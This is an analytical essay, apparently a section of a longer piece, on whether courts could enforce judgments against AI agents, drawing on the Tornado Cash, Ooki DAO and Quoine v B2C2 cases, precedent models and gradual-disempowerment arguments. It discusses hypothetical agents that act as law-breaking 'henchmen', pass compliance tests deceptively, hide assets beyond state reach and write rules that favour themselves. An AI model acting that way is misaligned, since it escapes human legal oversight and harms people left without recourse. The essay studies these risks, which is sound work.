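When nobody can upgrade a smart contract, a court has no keyholders to give orders to. Developers built part of Tornado Cash this way. The service, which runs on Ethereum, pools people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell who withdrew what. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that Tornado Cash also had changeable contracts, but that the lawsuit concerned the unchangeable ones.

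The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions law allows the Treasury to block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the judges held that something nobody can own isn't property. In the central passage, which the technology writer Molly White quotes, the court noted that more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a ceremony that permanently removed anyone's ability to update or control the code. Nobody could stop anyone else from using it, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, adds that the Treasury's own definition of property didn't help its case, because everything the definition lists, from mortgages to merchandise, can have an owner.

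The ruling interpreted only one sanctions law, and it concerned the program rather than the coins inside. When the sanctions began, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at Tornado Cash's addresses, and it could do the same with any other contract that held its coins. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that contracts with an upgrade mechanism may also still be sanctioned. If developers leave that mechanism out so that governments can't order them to change a contract, they also can't fix its mistakes.

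The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but prosecutors had already charged the people who wrote the software. A Dutch court convicted one developer of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges. These cases may discourage other developers, but they don't stop the code from running. Prosecution would also discourage nobody if an AI agent with no identifiable owner had written the code.

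Spreading control among many people can also leave a court without an obvious target. The company bZeroX ran a platform for leveraged bets on digital currencies until 2021, when its founders handed control to the holders of a token. The holders voted on how to run the platform, and their organisation became known as the Ooki DAO. In 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued it for offering illegal trades. The DAO had no office or director to receive the court papers, so the regulator delivered them through a chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum.

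The judge accepted this. In June 2023, he treated the DAO as a legal person, ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The DAO never appeared to defend the case, so the judgment is weak evidence that a court could control an organisation that fought back. The order to pay also didn't collect any money by itself.

The members faced a greater risk from a lawsuit over the theft of about $55 million from the same platform. In March 2023, another federal judge let the victims pursue a claim that the token holders were partners, which would make each of them liable for the whole loss. If AI agents held such tokens, a court would have to find the agents' owners before anyone could pay.

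### When programs agree to an absurd price

A court also needs a way to decide who is right when two programs make a deal no person would have made. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed about how to do this.

In April 2017, Quoine, which ran a digital currency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, and the orders gradually ran out. This made two customers who had borrowed ether look unable to repay, so the exchange's software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it had too little data, although the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

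Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms said completed orders were irreversible. Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 shouldn't profit from the mistake. That defence generally works only if the other side knew about the mistake, or should have known and behaved badly. But the programs had traded around midnight, when nobody was watching.

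The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and had set the price to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had found that the programmer mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The majority accepted this and ruled that the trades were valid. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how well the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

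According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, the dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who saw the trades and knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2 itself had noticed by the next morning, when it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's test would be hard to apply to AI agents because it was designed for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's programmer had also chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, and nobody sets an AI agent's prices so directly. Suppose agent B quoted $500,000 for the $5,000 job and a fault led agent A to accept. Under the majority's test, the judge would have to examine the intentions of a programmer who had probably never thought about translation prices. Under Mance's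 test, the retailer would have a good chance of getting out of the contract.

Finding the parties and the assets was easy in this case, because both companies were known and Quoine could edit its customers' balances. Even so, almost three years passed between the 13 trades and the appeal ruling.

The Court of Appeal left open whether someone can hold bitcoin in trust for another person. Singapore's High Court ruled in 2023 that a stablecoin can be held in trust, and the UK Parliament passed a law in 2025 confirming that digital assets can be property. Claimants who can show that particular coins are theirs can therefore ask for them back if the company holding them goes bankrupt, instead of sharing what is left with the company's creditors.

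### Rules written for agents

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid just because no human reviewed it. An automated system's actions count as those of the person using it, unless the parties agreed otherwise. But one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the first party knew, or should have known, that the other couldn't reasonably have expected that action.

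Under the model law, the translation business couldn't hold the retailer to the $500,000 quote, because it should have known that the retailer didn't expect to pay 100 times the normal price. This test is close to Mance's approach and doesn't require a judge to examine what a programmer was thinking. But the model law has no force until a legislature adopts it, and it works only if there is a user who can be held responsible for the system.

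The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol could give a judge better evidence of the terms the agents had accepted. This wouldn't have settled the argument in Singapore, where everyone knew what the programs had done but disagreed about whether it should be legally binding. Agents that wanted to avoid courts could also decline to use the protocol.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights, and that developers should have to build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their owners tell them to. The paper focuses on future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. Such agents could read ordinary laws and look up court rulings, so nobody would have to translate each law into code.

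They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever that benefits them. A henchman may behave well most of the time, as a drug smuggler may obey the speed limit. Suppose a court orders agent B to return the $5,000, but has only a 20% chance of tracing the money to B's owner. If being caught would cost the owner $15,000, ignoring the order would cost $3,000 on average, so a henchman would keep the money. The penalty would have to exceed $25,000 before a henchman would comply. A law-following agent would return the money whatever the penalty, even if it alone held the key to the wallet.

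O'Keefe and colleagues would not require agents to obey every minor rule, and would let them take some legal risks. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government work, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, and they are unsure when private businesses should face the same requirement. In high-stakes settings, they would make deployers show beforehand that their agents follow the law. They also suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing systems.

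It is hard to show beforehand that an agent will follow the law, for the same reason that one agent can't be sure another will keep a secret. A henchman, meaning an agent willing to break the law for its user, would have a strong incentive to pass any test. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect that there may be a market for henchmen. If so, the businesses that most need law-following agents will be the least willing to buy them.

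Even agents that always obeyed the law could send all their disputes to an AI arbitrator, because no law requires businesses to sue each other. The proposal would preserve courts' power over agents but give the agents no reason to bring their own disputes to court.

### What would have to change

Courts can act against agents today because the agents depend on people and companies that a state can find and punish. Each kind of dependence could end in a different way:

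| Where a court can act | What would make this fail |
|---|---|
| Owners and developers | Agents hold their own keys, and nobody can tell who owns or built them |
| Stablecoin issuers | Agents save and trade in currencies that no company can freeze |
| Operators of smart contracts | Agents use only contracts that nobody can change |
| Exchanges | Suppliers accept those currencies and can spend them without converting them |
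| Chips and data centres | Capable agents run on ordinary computers, or in countries that won't cooperate |
| Physical goods | Agents control the warehouses and factories and can keep officials out |

Some of these changes are already possible. Anyone can deploy an unchangeable contract, and an agent can create a key that its owner never sees. The last change is much harder, because agents would need enough physical power to resist a state. So an agent that earns digital currency and wants only digital services could become hard for a court to reach long before one that wants land or factories.

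Several of these changes would have to happen together before a state lost all its influence over agents that trade in the physical world. If agents stopped using exchanges, a government could still pressure data centres. But one change alone may be enough to stop the retailer from collecting $5,000, because shutting down a data centre would be far out of proportion to a single refund.

Speed is a problem even where a responsible company exists. If a court takes a day to order a freeze and agent B can swap its coins in ten seconds, the freeze will work only if agent B doesn't expect it. Judges can order a freeze without warning the other side, but an agent that has just delivered gibberish already has reason to expect one.

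Private enforcement may unintentionally help the court reach an agent's assets. If the $5,000 and the $2,000 bond sit in escrow for two weeks, the court has two weeks to send an order to the stablecoin issuer. Agents that keep no money in escrow are harder for a court to reach, but they have less security to offer a trading partner who doesn't know them.

States could also speed up their own procedures. Asanaliyev (2026), in *Digital Judgment*, argues that courts should recognise judgments recorded on a blockchain if they meet strict standards for authenticity and fair procedure. He reports that since March 2023, more than 3,500 Chinese courts have issued electronic documents that anyone can verify online. A bank can check that an order to release a debtor's money is genuine. A stablecoin issuer could do the same in seconds, but these checks save time only after a judge has ruled.

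A judge would probably need AI to reach the decision faster, because the judge also has to understand what the agents did. An agent could split $5,000 among 5,000 wallets and pass the money through a mixer, and a court order under the GENIUS Act has to specify which coins it covers. Software can trace much of this on a public ledger. If two advanced agents wrote a contract in a form no person could follow, it is less clear who could explain it. The judge could ask an AI model, but would then have to trust that model much as the two businesses would have to trust an AI arbitrator.

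## Whether human law would fade if AI agents stopped using it

Even if AI agents settled all their disputes with one another privately and took nothing from anyone, human law could still lose its importance in three ways. People might stop using it, officials might become unable to enforce it, or it might no longer suit the way people do business. A court in a quiet town may hear no contract cases all year but still send a bailiff as soon as someone wins one. A busy court may issue many judgments it can't enforce because the companies have nothing left to seize. Rules about horse-drawn wagons can stay valid and enforceable long after people have switched to cars.

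AI agents that stopped using the courts would directly reduce the use of human law. Enforcement would weaken only if their assets also moved out of the courts' reach, and the law would become outdated only if judges and legislators stopped learning from new business.

### Fewer trials, more law

Civil trials have already become much rarer in American courts. *The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter 2005) reports that 11% of federal civil cases reached trial in 1962 and only 1.8% in 2002. The number of trials fell by 20% over that period, even though courts closed five times as many cases. Galanter and Frozena (2015) report that state court civil trials in a sample of 45 large counties fell by 52% between 1992 and 2005.

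The decline has continued, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*:

| Year | Federal civil cases closed | Trials | Share reaching trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% |

But people still go to court. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending* shows that new federal civil cases rose 4.4% to 303,563 in the year to September 2025. Galanter found that the number of lawyers, spending on law and the amount of legal doctrine all grew while trials declined. He thinks the better explanations for the decline include the cost and risk of a trial, procedures that encourage parties to avoid one, and judges who increasingly see their job as resolving disputes.

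George and Yoon argue in *The Visible Trial* that counting trials misses most of what judges do. They found that judges decided over 60% of federal civil cases filed from 1980 to 2019 before trial, by ruling on them or dismissing them. Nearly a third of the dismissals were voluntary, so if the 60% includes those, judges decided closer to half. Settlements took longer on average than these early decisions, which suggests to George and Yoon that many parties settled after learning something from the judge.

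So law can remain important with very few trials. This is only partly reassuring about AI agents, because a party who settles a lawsuit has already gone to court and can still ask the judge to decide. If agents never file a case, judges have nothing to rule on. Galanter raises a milder version of this concern, suggesting that court decisions may be having less influence on the bargains people make out of court.

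### Precedents wear out

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treat past rulings as capital, like a factory's machines. These precedents lose value as circumstances change, and courts have to keep adding new ones. In symbols,

K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + I(t)

K(t) is the stock of useful precedents in year t, δ is the share that loses its value each year, and I(t) is the number of new ones.

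Suppose commercial law has 2,000 useful precedents, loses 5% of them a year and gains 100. The gains and losses cancel out, so the stock stays at 2,000. If AI agents then leave the courts and only 20 new precedents appear each year, the stock falls towards 400, because 5% of 400 is 20. It would fall faster if agents also changed how people did business, so that old rulings lost their value at 10% a year:

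| Years after agents leave | Stock if 5% wears out each year | Stock if 10% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,358 | 828 |
| 20 | 974 | 419 |
| 40 | 606 | 227 |

Landes and Posner estimated the rate of loss from the age of the cases that judges cited. Most of their estimates were between 2% and 7% a year, with about 4% for the common law, which includes contract law. A later study, *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, found faster losses. Between the rulings' first and twentieth years, citations to Supreme Court rulings fell by about 81% in the Supreme Court itself and 85% in the federal appeals courts. A constant loss of 8% to 10% a year would produce that decline, whereas 5% a year would produce a decline of only 62%. Citations are an imperfect measure because a ruling so clear that nobody argues about it may rarely be cited.

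A shortage of precedents can correct itself. When the law is unclear, the two sides of a dispute are more likely to disagree about who would win, so more disputes go to court and judges produce new precedents. Landes and Posner think this explains how English and American law could grow for centuries without anyone paying litigants to create rules. But they note that private arbitration settles disputes more cheaply and creates no precedents, which might justify subsidising courts or taxing arbitration. AI agents with a good private system could respond to unclear human law by avoiding it even more.

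The fall in trials doesn't show whether arbitration has already had this effect, because precedents come mainly from published appeal rulings and many trials only establish facts. Contract lawsuits are more relevant. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026) reports that one large category of federal contract cases was 42.4% smaller than in the same month five years earlier. But a single month is weak evidence, and the figure doesn't show whether the missing disputes went to arbitration or state courts, or never arose.

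Private judges can write opinions too, as the cotton trade's tribunals do, and agents could publish every ruling at almost no cost. But a judge might not treat those rulings as relevant to people who never joined the system.

People who rely on rulings that others paid for would lose the most. Suppose a freelance translator and a museum disagree about whether a translation is "natural". They can't afford an appeal, but today they can rely on a ruling from a dispute between two large companies. If the companies' agents settled such disputes privately, the translator might find only rulings from decades ago. The stock of rulings also wouldn't need to be as large, because its value depends on how many people use it, and the agents would no longer use it.

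### Law that suits AI agents better than people

Kolt expects AI agents to become deeply involved in human law rather than leave it. They would be subject to law in practice, because their actions could break it. They would use it when they made contracts or went to court, and they would help write, interpret and enforce it. This has already started on a small scale. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted.

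Lawmakers would then write rules for agents, agents would help write the next set, and those rules would influence how developers built later agents. This could keep commercial law up to date. An appeal court that heard thousands of disputes between agents would learn how they traded and could adapt its rulings to new kinds of deals.

But rules that suit agents may not suit people. Kolt imagines a standard of care that requires everyone to monitor more risks than a human could. An AI shipping agent might check 10,000 weather and traffic reports before every delivery. If courts treated that as reasonable care, a courier with one van would be negligent on every delivery. He could use an AI model to do the checking, but then he couldn't comply with the law without it.

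Agents might also write rules that favour themselves. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations and then trades under them. Kolt also worries about agents that detect and punish every minor offence, because people have sometimes changed unjust laws by breaking them openly.

Kolt calls the resulting loss of influence "legal disempowerment", and it could happen even while courts were busier than ever. He compares it to the history of corporations, which gained recognition as legal actors and then used their power to shape the law, sometimes for antisocial ends. The comparison also gives some reason for hope, since people without much legal knowledge still sue companies and win, thanks to the many rules that legislatures and judges have adapted to protect them. Whether that continued would depend on governments still having a reason to protect people.

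### What a government gains from good courts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need them. People pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter even more than voting. If AI systems did most of the work, paid most of the tax and staffed the security forces, a government could neglect people with much less harm to itself.

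Human law could fade without any AI seizing power. Companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, and governments replace officials to save money or keep up with other countries. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI for advice on what laws to pass and even what existing laws meant. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually be unable to understand the law without an AI to explain it.

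The argument can be applied to courts with a simple calculation. Suppose a government cares only about money and collects $100 in tax. Good courts cost it $5 and raise the tax it collects from anyone who uses them by 10%, because safer contracts encourage trade. People always use the courts, but AI-run firms may not:

| Tax from people | Tax from AI-run firms | Do the firms use the courts? | Extra tax from good courts | Worth $5? |
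|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | Yes | $10 | Yes |
| $80 | $20 | No | $8 | Yes |
| $20 | $80 | Yes | $10 | Yes |
| $20 | $80 | No | $2 | No |

In this example, the government might neglect its courts if people paid little of the tax and AI-run firms stopped using the courts, but not if only one of these happened. It wants good courts for people as long as they pay most of the tax. Even if their share falls, it wants good courts for the firms that still use them, and people benefit too. Agents that left human courts could therefore harm people who had never done business with them.

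Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can use it to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, goes further, claiming that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. Norway is a stronger counterexample, since it had a strong democracy and independent courts before it found oil and kept both afterwards. Oil money evidently doesn't ruin good institutions in every country, though Norway's government has always needed its people to work.

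Retired people are another counterexample. Many governments treat them generously because they vote, but retirees also have the support of their working children and of workers who expect to retire. That support would be weaker if hardly anyone worked.

*Position* proposes that governments introduce the AI tax early, before they lose the incentive to help people. Governments could then share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on such payments, because this shifts power from the people who live on them to the government. A right to the payments would protect people only as well as the courts enforced it. People might hope to be safer if they owned part of the AI economy.

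### The pensioner's shares

Suppose a pensioner owns 1,000 shares in a freight company with assets worth $100 per share, so her holding should be worth $100,000. Of each $100, $10 is in bank accounts and warehouses in Ohio. The other $90 is in a system run by AI agents, as digital currency and loans to other agents, and no court can enforce an order against it.

Her name is on the company's list of shareholders, and any judge would confirm that she owns the shares. They entitle her to a vote, any dividend the company declares, and part of what is left if it closes. But someone has to transfer the money, and the agents control nine-tenths of it.

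What her shares are worth depends on three conditions: where the assets are, whether a person can claim them there, and whether the state can force someone to release them. Let R be the assets per share that an ordinary court can reach, and S the assets in the agents' system. Let c be the chance that the system would honour a human shareholder's claim. Let e be the chance that the state could get the money by other means, such as threatening to shut down the data centre that the agents use. If either route is enough, the two chances are independent, and delays and legal costs are ignored, each share is worth

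V = R + S × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)]

| Where the assets are | Chance that the system pays her | Chance that the state can compel payment | Value of 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in Ohio | Not needed | Not needed | $100,000 |
| 90% in the agents' system | 100% | 0% | $100,000 |
| 90% in the agents' system | 30% | 50% | $68,500 |
| 90% in the agents' system | 0% | 50% | $55,000 |
| 90% in the agents' system | 0% | 0% | $10,000 |

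In the last row, she has lost 90% of her wealth although nobody has taken her shares. If the company closed and the agents refused to pay her, that refusal might well count as expropriation. But the share price would fall before they refused, because buyers would see that nobody could make the agents pay.

She might still receive dividends. The agents could pay them because they hoped to raise more money from people, or because their developers had built them to follow company law. Suppose they pay $3 per share each year, there is a 10% chance each year that they stop for good, and she could earn 5% interest elsewhere. The expected dividends are worth $18 per share, which would raise the value of her holding in the last row from $10,000 to $28,000. Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that people in a working legal system treat its rules as standards for their own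 conduct, even when nobody threatens to punish them. An agent that treated legal rules this way would pay her even if no court could force it to, though Kolt calls it an open question whether researchers can build such an agent.

The pensioner could also sell her shares to an agent. If the system honoured shareholders' claims only when they came from its own members, a member could buy her shares for $60 each and collect the full $100. Competition from other agents could push the price close to $100. But selling wouldn't help her if the system ignored the company's list of shareholders altogether.

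Growth could also hide her loss. Suppose the assets in the agents' system grow from $90 to $900 per share, and she has a 10% chance of receiving her part. Each share is again worth $100, including the $10 in Ohio. She is no poorer than when she started, but each share would be worth $910 if she could enforce her rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome where people stay rich in absolute terms but gradually lose influence over the economy.

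### Why human law might keep its importance

AI agents can't settle a divorce, a tenant's claim for a deposit or the burned shopper's claim without the people involved, so courts would still have disputes to hear. Courts can also survive a large change in the kinds of cases they hear. Galanter found that most federal civil trials in 1962 were about torts (wrongs such as causing an injury), but by 2002 most were about civil rights or prisoners' complaints. Law could stay important in daily life while governing a smaller part of the economy.

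Criminal law also doesn't need a supply of commercial rulings, since a judge can sentence a burglar without recent rulings about escrow. Landes and Posner estimated separate stocks of precedent for different fields at the start of 1974. In the federal appeals courts, criminal law accounted for about 38% of the total and the common law for about 23%. These shares are only a rough guide, because they warn that case counts are hard to interpret, and most contract law comes from state courts.

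Tax law is less independent, because a tax on sales or profits needs rules about what counts as a sale or a profit. A state that can tax AI-run firms by force may need its people less, but it could also make those firms pay their shareholders, since it can reach their assets. If it can't reach those assets, it still depends on its people for revenue and has good reason to help the pensioner, but may be unable to. So a state is unlikely to be both fully indifferent to people and fully powerless over agents.

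One worrying exception is that agents might pay tax voluntarily so that the state would leave them alone. The government would then have income that didn't depend on its people, and a reason not to press the agents on the pensioner's behalf.

Large private systems such as the cotton trade's tribunals and international arbitration haven't made state law unimportant, which is somewhat reassuring. But these systems cover only part of the economy, and the traders who use them have homes and bank accounts that a court can reach. They are weaker evidence about a system that held most of the world's wealth and whose members needed nothing from a state.

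AI could also make courts cheap enough to win users back. If an AI-assisted court cut the cost of the retailer's lawsuit from $1,000 to $20, a retailer with a 60% chance of winning would find it worth suing for as little as $34, instead of about $1,667. Galanter lists cost among the likely reasons for the decline in trials, so some parties would probably return, possibly including the companies behind the AI agents.

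The stock of precedents could recover too. If it had fallen to 974 after 20 years, adding 100 precedents a year would bring it back to about 1,630 in another 20 years, and adding 300 a year would bring it past 2,000 in five. A court that used AI could easily publish that many, but people would have to be able to follow them. A judge could help by publishing only the rulings that settled a new question, in language that the translator and the museum could understand without hiring an AI model.
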